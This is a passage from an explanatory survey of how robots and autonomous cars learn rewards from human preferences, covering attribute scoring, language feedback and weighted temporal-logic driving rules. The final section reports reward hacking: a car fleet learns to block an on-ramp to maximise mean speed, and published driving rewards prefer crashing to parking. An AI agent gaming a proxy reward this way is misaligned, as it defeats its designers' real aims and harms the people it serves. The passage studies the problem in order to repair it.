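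| How to count the builder's work | Answers | Walker pays off with | Lane-Change pays off with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per clip | 200 | User 3 | User 2 |
| One rating per clip and attribute | 400 | User 5 | User 3 |
| Complete orderings from pairwise comparisons | 2,490 | User 31 | User 16 |

The network may not need complete orderings, in which case the last row is too pessimistic. But AlignDiff, a later system that learned attribute strengths from pairwise labels, used label counts of the same order of magnitude. On a task with two attributes, it did almost as well with 2,000 labels as with 10,000, and 16% worse with 500.

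Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so 2,490 comparisons would take two to three and a half hours. A manufacturer with a few dozen customers would easily make up that time, and a returning customer who wants a different walk for the daytime counts as another user. For a person who trains one robot for one purpose, ordinary comparisons are less work. The calculation leaves out the work of making the recordings and averages only over successful trials. Guan and colleagues said they next wanted to reduce the builder's annotation effort.

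### Failures at the ends of the scale

Both methods failed more often when the target was extreme, such as a very soft or very reckless movement. In one Walker trial, the simulated user wanted larger steps, and the search raised the target for step size from 18.51 to 18.62, but the steps didn't get any larger and the search got stuck. Scores cannot go above 20, so the target had little room left to rise. In Lane-Change, the agent could not increase its distance to the car behind when it was also supposed to steer very gently.

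Guan and colleagues checked which part of RBA-Global was causing the problem. The strength scores matched a hand-written measure of each attribute well, even at the extremes, so the problem was mainly in the reward. They find this unsurprising, because the scoring network has to learn only one ordering per attribute, while the reward needs a different one for every possible target.

RBA-Local also sometimes failed by reproducing the anchor unchanged when the robot was taking very large steps and the user asked for a softer walk. The method keeps no bounds from earlier answers, so repeating the request doesn't narrow the search.

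These failures would matter to an owner who wanted the robot to walk as softly as possible at night, because that target lies at the end of the scale.

Finer control was also harder. When the team repeated the experiment with five to ten times as many buckets, RBA-Global with numbered attributes reached between 55% and 80% of the targets in each domain, using seven or eight answers on average. RBA-Local reached between 25% and 45%. On Lane-Change, RBA-Local reached fewer targets than the baseline, which reached 35% but needed 286 answers.

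### A softness that had a formula

In these experiments, a program that knew the target gave the feedback in place of a human user, based on hand-written measures of each attribute. For softness on Walker, it used the speed of the feet while moving and on landing, which is close to the quantity that Watanabe and colleagues used to make aibo quieter. The "softness" that the network learned was therefore already explicit knowledge, and an engineer could have put it directly into a reward.

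Checking what the network has learned against a known formula is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the method can learn a quality that people can only judge by eye. The simulated users also never misjudged a clip or changed their minds, and they knew exactly what they wanted from the start. A real owner might realise only after seeing the third clip that a very soft walk is annoyingly slow.

The recordings were synthetic as well. They came from programmed movements and from agents trained with elaborate rewards and fixed constraints, so someone had already found a way to produce both soft and hard walks. Guan and colleagues point out that large public datasets of driving and human movement could replace this step for some skills.

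The recordings also have to supply everything about the movement that the attributes leave out. In the paper, the user sets only softness and step size, and the reward is meant to make the walk natural. But every label used to train the reward concerns distance from a target, and every clip shows a competent walk, so the reward never learns to penalise a grotesque walk with the right attribute scores. The reward is safest when the agent can choose only among movements like those in the recordings.

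When a quality has a formula, there is little reason to learn it from labels. *PrefO2O* (2026) scores the movements of a robot hand on three attributes that its researchers wrote as formulas, which require no labels. Path directness is the straight-line distance between the start and end of a movement divided by the length of the path the hand took. A hand that travels 50 centimetres to reach a point 40 centimetres away scores 0.8. The other two attributes measure how much closer the hand gets to the object and how smoothly it moves.

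*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) uses written attributes to give a person direct control over an agent. The agent trains with several extra rewards, each for a behaviour that people can understand, and the reward weights change at random between episodes. The agent takes the current weights as input, so it learns how to behave under different weightings. After training, a person can change a weight by hand and the agent responds at once.

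### Labels from people, and a quality without a formula

How human a movement looks is a better test of tacit knowledge than softness measured by foot speed. In *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers watched pairs of clips of simulated robots and marked which one showed more of each attribute. The attributes for a two-legged walker included speed, stride length and "humanness".

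Their strength model uses the same Bradley-Terry form as RBA-Global but takes in the whole trajectory at once. They criticise Guan and colleagues' method because it judges single steps. The criticism is partly fair, since in the Manipulator domain Guan and colleagues had to join five consecutive states into one so that the network could detect unsteadiness. Detecting a limp, which shows only over several strides, would require joining many more states.

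Dong and colleagues also object that an agent has to retrain whenever the user changes a setting, so they don't use a reward. They score a large set of recordings with the strength model, then train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible trajectory in a series of small steps. The user sets only the strengths that matter. The diffusion model generates several plans, the strength model picks the one closest to the settings, and the robot carries out the first step of that plan before planning again. Guan and colleagues had considered training a policy directly on attribute scores, but preferred a reward because other optimisation methods can use it too.

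For the evaluation, each system produced three videos, with one attribute set to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The researchers shuffled the videos and asked people to order them by that attribute. They collected 2,160 questionnaires from 424 people. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

| Attribute labels used in training | AlignDiff | Learned reward, after Guan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
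| From a script, average of three robots | 74% | 30% |
| From people, average of three robots | 85% | 25% |
| From people, humanness on the two-legged walker | 93% | 64% |
| From people, humanness on the humanoid | 73% | 22% or less |

The learned reward in the last row scored exactly 0%, because that system never learned a useful policy on the humanoid. The system is also Dong and colleagues' own adaptation, trained only on fixed recordings, so the table doesn't show how well the original method would have done. The more important result is that people who had never seen the training labels put AlignDiff's "more human" and "less human" walks in the intended order, even though nobody had defined that quality. Labels from people also gave better results than labels from a script, perhaps because a script can separate two speeds that look the same to a viewer.

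AlignDiff is flexible but slow, because it generates each plan in many small steps. It also depends on good recordings. When half of the recordings were of random behaviour, its score for matching the requested strengths fell from 0.63 to 0.38.

### Qualities nobody has named

All these systems offer the user a fixed vocabulary. A user who dislikes how the robot sways can't correct it with controls labelled "softness" and "step size". Guan and colleagues tried to find attributes automatically by training a network, without labels, to compress the Lane-Change recordings into a few numbers. The network grouped clips that looked alike, but it missed subtle differences that mattered, and none of its numbers ordered the clips in a way that made sense to people.

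They suggest that in extreme cases the end user could label a new attribute. The user would then be doing the builder's work, and the benefit to that one user would have to justify the effort.

A person may teach a new quality with less effort by showing it. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), a robot learns features from short recorded movements called traces. In one test, it had to keep an open cup away from a laptop but could move a closed cup anywhere. The researchers supplied traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. An older method that ignored object properties learned the same rule for both cups. Models that represented the objects and their properties as a graph learned almost perfectly that the closed cup needed no special care. A quality such as "careful" may likewise depend on what the robot is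 carrying, which a single scale for the whole skill does not capture.

### Asking which features matter

Another way to get more from each answer is to keep the comparison and ask for the reason. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of scores for separate features. People compare two examples as a whole and also feature by feature. With L_whole and L_features as the cross-entropy losses for the two kinds of answer, the training program minimises

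$$L = (1 - \beta)\, L_{\text{whole}} + \beta\, L_{\text{features}}$$

with β = 0.5 in the experiments.

People also say which features decided their choice, and the system treats the others as irrelevant. Suppose a walk has six features and the owner prefers clip A "because it's softer". Swapping any combination of the other five features, such as speed, between A and B should then leave the preference unchanged. These swaps can produce 2⁵ = 32 versions of the pair, so one answer yields up to 31 additional labels. One remark about size would also be enough to separate size from colour in Hwang and colleagues' red and blue boxes, which a thousand plain comparisons could not do.

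Peng and colleagues tested the idea on choices between mushrooms with six features and between flights with eight. With simulated answers about mushrooms, the full method needed the fewest examples to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. It also did better than plain comparisons on flights, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from descriptions that real people wrote.

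In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, the method again learned faster than plain comparisons. People who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences and took longer than those who compared only whole mushrooms. Those who also described the important features showed no significant increase in difficulty or time, which is odd if, as the paper describes it, they made the same feature comparisons and wrote a description as well. With 12 people per group, the difference may be chance, and a real increase in effort could easily go unnoticed.

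The participants had also learned the reward beforehand and had to apply it, so the study shows that people can pass on explicit preferences. A robot's movement adds a further obstacle, because the system can swap the colours of two mushrooms but cannot swap the softness of two recorded walks without making new ones. It could instead swap the walks' attribute scores, so a strength model like RBA-Global's might supply the missing features.

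### Comments in ordinary language

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, replace the list of attributes with free comments such as "move farther from the stove". One network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and a language model turns a comment into another list ψ of the same length. Training uses pairs of trajectories with a sentence that describes how they differ. It adjusts both networks until the step from φ_A to φ_B points in the same direction as ψ, using the loss

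$$L_{\text{align}} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\psi \cdot (\varphi_B - \varphi_A)}}$$

The sentence describes a difference and expresses no preference, much as the builder in RBA-Global ranks clips by softness without liking soft walks.

When a user comments on a clip, the system adds ψ to φ to get an imaginary better trajectory and trains the reward to rank it above the clip. On the assumption that people mention what matters most, the imaginary trajectory should also rank above those that other comments would have produced.

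Suppose φ has only two numbers, for speed and distance from the stove, and the reward learned so far is half the speed plus twice the distance. A clip at (0.2, 0.1) has a reward of 0.3. The comment "Move farther from the stove" adds (0, 1), raising the reward to 2.3, while "Move faster" would have added (1, 0), raising it to 0.8. If the user asks for more distance, the Bradley-Terry model gives that choice a probability of 0.88 when the alternative is leaving the clip unchanged, and 0.82 when the alternative is more speed. Training raises both probabilities, so a single comment teaches the system both which direction the user prefers and how important it is.

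Ten people tried this with a real robot arm that had to take a spoon off a hook without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 comments and made 20 comparisons, and half the group started with each method. The comments led to survey scores that were 23.9% higher on average. Even including typing, each comment took 11.3% less time than a comparison. Nine people were satisfied with the time commenting took, but only one was satisfied with the time comparisons took. However, more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than comments (six).

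Unlike the experiments with RBA-Global, this study had real users, but it still depended on a builder, who had recorded 321 trajectories of the arm and matched them with sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success at the task. The researchers used formulas to measure all three and produce the training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can handle comments only about objects from that data, so users who comment in free language are still limited to the builder's vocabulary. The training also keeps ψ at a length of about 1, which makes it hard to distinguish "slightly faster" from "much faster".

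They also tried using each comment just to find a better clip, without learning a reward. Simulated users improved the robot's behaviour this way but did not reach the best trajectory, because the system did not store earlier comments and could cycle between good trajectories. RBA-Local doesn't store earlier requests either, so it could have the same problem.

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, improved the choice of clips by showing users the clip on which a comment should reveal the most about the reward. In a further user study, this raised survey scores by 8.31% on average compared with random clips.

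### Trade-offs between qualities

A request for "softer" specifies which way to change the robot's behaviour, but not what to give up in exchange. *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback* (Tien, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to move quickly and stay away from fragile objects, but has to choose between a clip of it moving fast close to them and a clip of it moving slowly at a distance. The paper presents this as a weakness of comparisons, since the person would rather comment on each quality separately. But the choice is informative, because it shows which quality matters more when the robot cannot have both.

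RBA-Global does not ask the user which attribute matters more. Its reward depends on the straight-line distance from the target, so a one-point error in softness counts as much as a one-point error in step size. If the robot comes to a staircase where it cannot both take small steps and tread softly, which one it sacrifices depends on the scales the network happened to learn.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a formal reason to keep comparisons when rewards are weighted sums of features. A correction is a comparison between what the robot did and an improved version from the same starting state. Free comparisons can also pair trajectories with different starting states, and the paper proves that they leave less uncertainty about the weights than corrections do. This result is about how much each kind of answer can rule out in total,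 and a user who gives only four answers will still get closer to the behaviour they want by saying "softer".

A system can also combine the two kinds of answer. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) use a language model to track which preferences are still plausible, given both a person's comments and their rankings of trajectories. An owner could then set the walk with a few words and use comparisons only for the staircase.

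## Driving rules in temporal logic with weights learned from preferences

A self-driving car should obey traffic law whatever its passenger prefers. Drivers sometimes prefer to roll slowly through a stop sign, which is illegal, and a reward learned from their comparisons could teach the car to do the same. In *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024) write the traffic rules as a temporal logic formula that users cannot change. They use comparisons only to learn how much each part of the formula should count when the car chooses among legal ways of driving.

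### Signal temporal logic and robustness

The formulas are written in signal temporal logic (STL), the language for timed rules that Gómez Ruiz and colleagues combined with reward machines. A *signal* is a recording of quantities such as a car's position and speed at every time step. Each predicate is an inequality of the form f(s(t)) ≥ 0, where s(t) is the signal at time t. If d is the distance to a pedestrian in metres, "at least 2 metres away" becomes d − 2 ≥ 0. Formulas combine predicates using "not", "and" and "or", and the time operators "always", "eventually" and "until", which can apply to a limited period such as the next ten seconds.

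A signal either satisfies a formula or violates it, and its *robustness*, written ρ, measures by how much. For a predicate, robustness is simply the value of f. A car 5 metres from the pedestrian has a robustness of 3, and a car at 1.5 metres has −0.5. The other values follow from these:

$$\rho(\text{not } A) = -\rho(A), \qquad \rho(A \text{ and } B) = \min(\rho(A), \rho(B)), \qquad \rho(A \text{ or } B) = \max(\rho(A), \rho(B))$$

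As in Adalat and Belardinelli's graded monitors, "always" takes the lowest value over time and "eventually" takes the highest. If the car passes the pedestrian at distances of 6, 3 and 5 metres, the robustness of "always at least 2 metres away" is 1, because the shortest distance is 1 metre more than the minimum. For "A until B", each moment is given the lower of B's value at that moment and A's lowest value up to then, and the robustness is the highest of these results.

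Robustness is *sound*, which means that the signal satisfies the formula if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. If the value is zero, the signal may or may not satisfy the formula.

### Adding weights

Plain robustness treats all parts of a formula alike. In *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020) give the example of a signal that has to rise above zero within five steps. A signal that does so at the first step gets the same score as one that does so at the last, although a user may well prefer the earlier one. They added positive weights to the operators so that some rules and some moments can count more than others.

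In the version that Karagulle and colleagues use, each operator multiplies the values beneath it by their weights before it takes the lowest or highest. With r for weighted robustness,

$$r(A \text{ and } B) = \min(w_1\, r(A),\; w_2\, r(B)), \qquad r(\text{eventually } A) = \max_t\; w_t\, r(A, t)$$

The paper's example is a signal with two quantities over four steps. The first, s₁, takes the values 1, −1, −2, −2, and the second, s₂, takes the values 1, 1, 1, 2. The formula is "eventually, −s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0". The weights on "and" are 1 and 2, and the weights on the four steps are 1.5, 0.3, 3 and 1.2.

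| Step | −s₁ | s₂ | Plain "and" | Weighted "and" | Weight of the step | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | min(−1, 2) = −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | min(1, 2) = 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | min(2, 2) = 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | min(2, 4) = 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

"Eventually" takes the highest value, so the plain robustness is 2 and the weighted robustness is 6. The weights also change which step determines the score, from the fourth to the third.

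### Why preferences cannot override a rule

In the table, the weights change the size of some values but never their sign. The same is true for any formula. A predicate has no weight, so its value is the same in both versions. Multiplying a value by a positive weight keeps its sign. The lowest of several values is positive only if all of them are, and the highest is positive if at least one is, whatever their sizes. "Not" reverses the sign in both versions. The weighted and plain scores therefore have the same sign at every level, from the predicates up to the whole formula.

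A trajectory that breaks the rules by some margin has a negative score under every set of weights, and one that keeps them by some margin has a positive score, so the first can never outscore the second. If a user prefers a rolling stop to a full one, no weights can reproduce that preference. The learning program searches for weights that order as many pairs as possible the way the user did, so it gets this pair wrong and fits as many of the others as it can.

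The proof requires positive weights, since a weight of zero would cancel a rule. It also requires nonzero scores, which was a problem for the stop sign rule. In STL, "speed equals zero" means that the speed v satisfies both v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0, so the robustness is the lower of v and −v, which is never positive. Every car that stopped correctly would score exactly zero, and no weights could rank one stop above another. The team replaced the condition with an artificial quantity that is plus infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity when it is moving, so the other parts of the formula determine the score of a car that stops.

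### The pilot study

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing, with eight participants each. At the stop sign, the car had to stop before the sign, stay there until the end of the recording, and never roll backwards. At the crossing, while a pedestrian was present and the car had not reached the crosswalk, it had to wait before the crosswalk and keep below a speed limit.

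For each scene, the team simulated 100 trajectories that obeyed the rules, made 50 pairs whose trajectories were different enough to tell apart, and asked each person which trajectory in each pair they preferred. They trained each method on 35 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits. To find weights, they drew 1,000 random sets and kept the one that best fitted the training answers. Multiplying all the outermost weights by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. The team proved that the search can be limited to weights between 0 and 1. They also tried gradient-based optimization, which was slower.

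The two baselines were a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes. Both described each trajectory by its plain robustness and the strength of its movements in five frequency bands.

In a separate test of safety, the team used one participant's answers about the stop sign to train the methods on 50 pairs of legal trajectories, then tested them on 100 pairs of one legal and one illegal trajectory. They repeated the test after adding 50 of these mixed pairs to the training data, using 50 others for testing.

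| Method | Preferences predicted, stop sign | Preferences predicted, crossing | Legal choices after legal examples only | Legal choices after mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted formula, gradient search | 72.4% | Too slow | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bradley-Terry model | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

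The formula predicted preferences about as well as the baselines. Its lead at the crossing was small for a sample of eight people, and it had almost no lead at the stop sign. Participants answered the stop-sign questions twice, and every method did worse for those whose answers were less consistent between the two rounds.

The baselines made more illegal choices than random guessing would have. Their inputs included plain robustness, which is negative for every illegal trajectory, but they had trained only on legal examples and so had not learned what a negative value means. Training on a mix of legal and illegal examples largely solved the problem. The team objects that real recordings of illegal driving are often impossible to collect, that simulated ones may be unrealistic, and that good results on 50 pairs do not guarantee a legal choice on the next pair.

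The proof already guarantees the weighted formula's 100%, so the test is informative only about the baselines. The test also omits an obvious alternative, which is to discard the trajectories that violate the plain formula and let any preference model choose among the rest. This would give the same guarantee. The weighted formula has the advantage of combining the rules and the preferences in a single score that planning software can maximise directly, but this study used it only to rank finished recordings.

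### Twelve questions in a driving simulator

The team said that even 50 comparisons could be overwhelming. In a second study from 2024, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles*, Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues chose each question based on the earlier answers. Their system starts with a random sample of weight sets and treats them all as equally likely to match the user. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, with weighted robustness in place of total reward, to estimate how a user with each set would answer. It then asks the question that should reveal the most and updates the probabilities after the answer. With simulated users, it typically needed 10 questions to find the right weights, compared with about 25 when it picked questions at random.

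Eleven people then sat in a driving simulator with a wraparound screen and compared drives within two scenes, passing a pedestrian and overtaking a car on a motorway. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 legal trajectories for each scene, with instructions such as "aggressive" or "cautious". The team discarded one person's overtaking data, which left 21 sessions of at most 12 questions each.

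The learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used to learn them. On three new questions at the end of each session, they agreed with 79% of the answers, or 86% in the sessions where the system was confident of its weights. Guessing would give 50%. All three questions compared the trajectory the system ranked highest with others, including the one it ranked lowest, so they are a weak test of how well it ordered the trajectories in between.

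Both formulas included conditions unrelated to traffic law. At the crossing, these were limits on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Any reasonable driver stays within these limits, and the researchers added them only to give the formula more weights to capture preferences. This is a neat way to bring taste into a safety formula, because the distance from a limit measures how smooth the ride is even when nobody exceeds the limit.

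### Finding the best weights

Random search may miss the best weights. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some of the unknowns are whole numbers and every constraint limits a weighted sum of the unknowns. Standard solvers can find an answer to such a program and prove that no other is better.

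Weighted robustness does not have this form, because the weights of nested operators multiply each other. At the third step of the worked example, the value of s₂ is 1. "And" multiplies it by 2 and "eventually" multiplies the result by 3, to give 6. Logarithms turn these products into sums:

$$\ln(3 \times 2 \times 1) = \ln 3 + \ln 2 + \ln 1 \approx 1.10 + 0.69 + 0 = 1.79$$

The solver can therefore find the logarithms of the weights and convert them back afterwards. A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so taking logarithms doesn't change which item is lowest or highest at any step of the calculation.

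But negative numbers have no logarithm, and even a trajectory that follows the rules can have negative values along the way, like the −1 at the first step of the example. The team removes them by *structural pruning*, which deletes every branch of the calculation whose sign differs from that of the whole. The example satisfies its formula, so "eventually" will always pick a step with a positive value, and the program can delete the first step because it can't affect the score under any weights. If a trajectory breaks the rules, only negative values remain after pruning, so the program uses the logarithms of their absolute values and swaps "lowest" and "highest". The team proved that neither pruning nor taking logarithms changes which weights are best. Pruning also makes the problem smaller.

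Their first test was a simulated robot that had to visit one of two areas within ten seconds, reach a third in the next ten, and avoid an unsafe square in the middle. The researchers made up preferences for five pairs of trajectories, learned weights from them, and computed the trajectory with the highest score. They repeated this with one preference reversed and then with all five reversed, and got a different trajectory each time. The paper presents this as responsiveness to small changes, but with so few answers, one careless reply can also send the robot along a different, though still safe, path.

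The second test used Formula 1 races at Monza, with the cars ranked by finishing order rather than by safety or personal taste. The temporal logic formula had five parts, covering laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car in front, lap times and pit stops. The team learned the weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races and used them to predict the 2025 finishing order. The table shows the percentage of car pairs that each method put in the right order. The figures for random search are averages over 1,000 runs.

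| Cars that did not start or finish | Formula | Earlier races, random search | Earlier races, solver | 2025 race, random search | 2025 race, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | All five parts | 86.7% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Left out | Without lap times | 86.7% | 93.9% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| Included | All five parts | 81.2% | 85.3% | 78.8% | 85.3% |
| Included | Without lap times | 81.3% | 90.2% | 78.9% | 64.7% |

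The solver always fitted the earlier races better than random search did, even though the researchers stopped it after four hours, before it could guarantee the best weights. On the new race it beat random search in only one case out of four, and in the last row it did much worse, which the team attributes to overfitting. The solver optimises the weights for the answers already given, but a user who has answered a few dozen questions cares about behaviour they haven't seen yet. Leaving out lap times improved the fit to the earlier races but made the prediction worse, so a high training score does not show that the formula contains the right parts.

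### What a weight means

The 2025 paper also states that each learned weight directly shows how important its part of the formula is, and that racing teams could use this information. The driving-simulator study, however, points out that the size of a weight is hard to interpret, because the same large weight can make a rule more or less likely to decide the score, depending on the rule's position in the formula.

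Suppose rule A has a weight of 4, rule B has a weight of 2, and a car satisfies both by a margin of 0.25. The weighted values are 1 for A and 0.5 for B. The score for "A and B" is the lower of the two, which is B's 0.5, even though A has the larger weight. If the car breaks both rules by 0.25, the weighted values are −1 and −0.5, and the score is A's −1.

Mehdipour and colleagues' original formula avoids this reversal. It converts the weights into shares, here 2/3 and 1/3, then multiplies the margin of each broken rule by that rule's share and the margin of each kept rule by one minus its share. The score is then about 0.08 when the car keeps both rules and −0.17 when it breaks both, and rule A determines the score in both cases. Karagulle and colleagues' plain multiplication is simpler and suits the logarithms, but a user who wants to know what the system has learned would do better to look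 at how it ranks some trajectories than at the weights.

### Rankings that a formula cannot produce

All this work assumes that the right weights can express whatever order a user prefers. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, showed that this depends on how the formula is written. They call a formula *rank-realizable* over a set of trajectories if every possible ranking of them without ties results from some choice of weights.

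Their example uses the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" and four trajectories, each a single time step long, with (x, y) values of (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). Trajectory 1 satisfies the first condition by a large margin and the second by a tiny one, trajectory 4 does the opposite, and the other two fall in between. The score is the lower of w₁x and w₂y, so the ranking depends only on the ratio of the two weights.

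| w₂ divided by w₁ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 8 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| 1/2 | 3, 2, 4, 1 |
| 1/8 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| 1/100 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

As the ratio falls, each pair of trajectories changes places exactly once. There are six pairs, so at most seven of the 24 possible rankings can occur, and seven is the number the paper gives. These exact values produce only six because two pairs change places at the same ratio, while slightly uneven values produce the seventh. The two best trajectories are always neighbours in the list, so no weights can produce the order 1, 4, 2, 3 for a user who likes both extremes and dislikes compromises.

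The researchers then joined the formula to a copy of itself with "or", giving "(x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0) or (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)", which is true in exactly the same cases. But each copy has its own weights, and the score is the higher of the two results, so one copy can favour trajectories with a large x and the other those with a large y. This formula can produce all 24 rankings. To rank the trajectories in the order 1, 4, 2, 3, one copy can have weights of 6.4 on x and 0.3 on y, and the other 0.35 on x and 7.2 on y, with weights of 1 on "or". The four trajectories then score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8.

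Adding weights does not always help. Joining the two copies with "and" adds as many weights as joining them with "or" but produces no new rankings, because the lowest of several lowest values is still the lowest value overall. For "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0", however, only a copy joined with "and" helps. The team has no general rule for when a copy will help.

They also define the *rank-capacity* of a formula as the size of the largest set of trajectories over which it is rank-realizable. The formula for the robot that had to visit two areas has a capacity of at least 45, the largest number of trajectories they tested within an hour. But they could not confirm that the same formula can produce every ranking of 12 actual robot trajectories, several of which were nearly identical. Their test cannot show that a ranking is impossible, so this case remains open. The 45 trajectories may include movements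 that no real robot could make.

The result means that a poor fit does not prove that the user was inconsistent, because the formula may be unable to express their ranking. Copying a clause is a simple remedy that leaves the traffic rules unchanged, but a rule that appears twice with different weights is even harder to interpret. The user must also answer more questions, since singling out one of 24 equally likely rankings takes at least five error-free answers, compared with three for one of seven.

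Copying cannot remove another limit. The score combines margins using only positive weights, "lowest" and "highest", so a larger margin can never lower it. Suppose the only rule is to stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian, and one car keeps 3 metres away throughout while another keeps 6. The second car scores at least as high whatever the weights. A passenger who finds 6 metres excessive can't teach the car to prefer 3 unless the formula also contains a condition on which the closer car does better, such as reaching the other side of the junction in time.

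### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only the rules in the formula. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), which translates parts of the United Kingdom's Highway Code into logic, quotes the rule that drivers at a junction with a stop sign must stop behind the line and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic before moving off. The stop-sign formula in the pilot study covers only stopping behind the line. A car could stop there and then pull out in front of a lorry without violating the formula, because the recording ends with the car standing still.

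Traffic law also has exceptions, and sometimes no legal option exists. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car whose lane is blocked, so it can't reach the other side without leaving its lane or entering the blocked area. Every trajectory that gets there has a negative score, so the guarantee no longer helps, and the weights determine which rule the car breaks. Suppose one trajectory leaves the lane by 1 metre and another enters the blocked area by half a metre. With weights of 0.2 on the lane rule and 1 on the obstacle rule, the scores are −0.2 and −0.5, so the car leaves its lane. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the scores are −0.9 and −0.05, so it drives into the obstruction.

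Mehdipour and colleagues intended their weights for such conflicts, but assumed that someone would choose the weights deliberately. Weights learned from a passenger's preferences among legal ways of driving are a bad basis for resolving these conflicts. A safer design would set the priority order of the rules separately. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes systems that break a low-priority rule only to keep a more important one, as well as logics of obligation and permission that can state exceptions.

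Perception errors are another gap, because the formula is evaluated on the car's measurements. The crossing rule applies only if a pedestrian is present, so if the sensors miss the pedestrian, the car satisfies the rule by an infinite margin while driving straight over the crosswalk. Even small errors can change the result. In the simulator study, a trajectory that ranked fourth out of 17 for one participant fell to last place after the researchers added slight random noise, which made it violate the formula. Karagulle and colleagues count this sensitivity as a strength because the score reacts to violations that other similarity measures would overlook, but noise can also hide a real violation.

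Plain robustness offers some protection against sensor error. If a car's measured distance exceeds the required minimum by 0.5 metres and its sensors are off by at most 0.3 metres, the car has kept the rule. Weighted robustness can't be read as a margin in metres because the weights rescale it, so a designer who wants a safety margin has to require it of the unweighted formula.

Finally, if two trajectories have the same values on every predicate at every moment, they get the same score whatever the weights. The formula for the crossing in the pilot study refers only to the car's position along the road, its speed and the presence of a pedestrian. If a passenger dislikes the way the car drifts from side to side within its lane, the weights can't capture that, however many questions the passenger answers. Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs experts to write the formulas,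 and suggest that language models could translate ordinary descriptions into temporal logic. This would help only passengers who can say what bothers them about the ride.

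## Hand-written rewards corrected by human preferences

Weighting formulas can rank behaviour only if the formulas describe it correctly, and a hand-written reward may contain an error that nobody notices until an agent has trained on it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives an example from a traffic simulator, where a fleet of self-driving cars has to merge onto a motorway. When the reward is the mean speed of all vehicles, the fleet learns to block the on-ramp.

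Suppose 40 cars are on the motorway and five are waiting to join. If the fleet lets them in, all 45 slow to 20 metres per second. If it blocks the ramp, the 40 continue at 30 and the five stand still, so the mean speed is about 26.7 metres per second. Blocking earns the higher reward, even though the five waiting drivers never reach the motorway.

Mean speed was a *proxy reward*, a hand-written stand-in for the real aim of short journeys for everyone. An agent is *reward hacking* when it scores highly on a proxy through behaviour the designer did not want. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

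Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use two formal definitions of reward hacking from earlier work. Under the stricter one, a proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. The other compares the agent with a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward while the reference policy is in control, and hacking occurs only if the best policy for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

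### Faulty rewards from experts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined rewards from published research on self-driving cars. They could compare a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with leaving the car parked under nine of these rewards, and the crash had the higher return under seven.

They also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favoured parking over driving. Suppose parking scores 0, a completed trip 10 and a crash halfway −90. Driving then has the higher expected score if more than nine trips in ten succeed. On one-kilometre trips, that threshold is one crash every 9.5 kilometres. Even the strictest of the nine rewards favoured driving at up to 2,000 times the crash rate the team roughly estimated for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world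 safety standards don't apply.

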